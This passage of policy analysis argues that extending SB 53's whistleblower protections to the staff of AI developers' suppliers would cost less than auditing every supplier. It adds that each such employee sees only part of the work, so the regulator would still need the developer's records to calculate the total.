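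Extending SB 53's whistleblower protections to suppliers' staff would be cheaper than auditing every supplier. A contractor's employees know how much text they generated and discarded, and a cloud provider's engineers may know that a customer moved a half-trained model from another provider. But each person would usually see only one part of the work, so the regulator would still need the developer's records to calculate the total.
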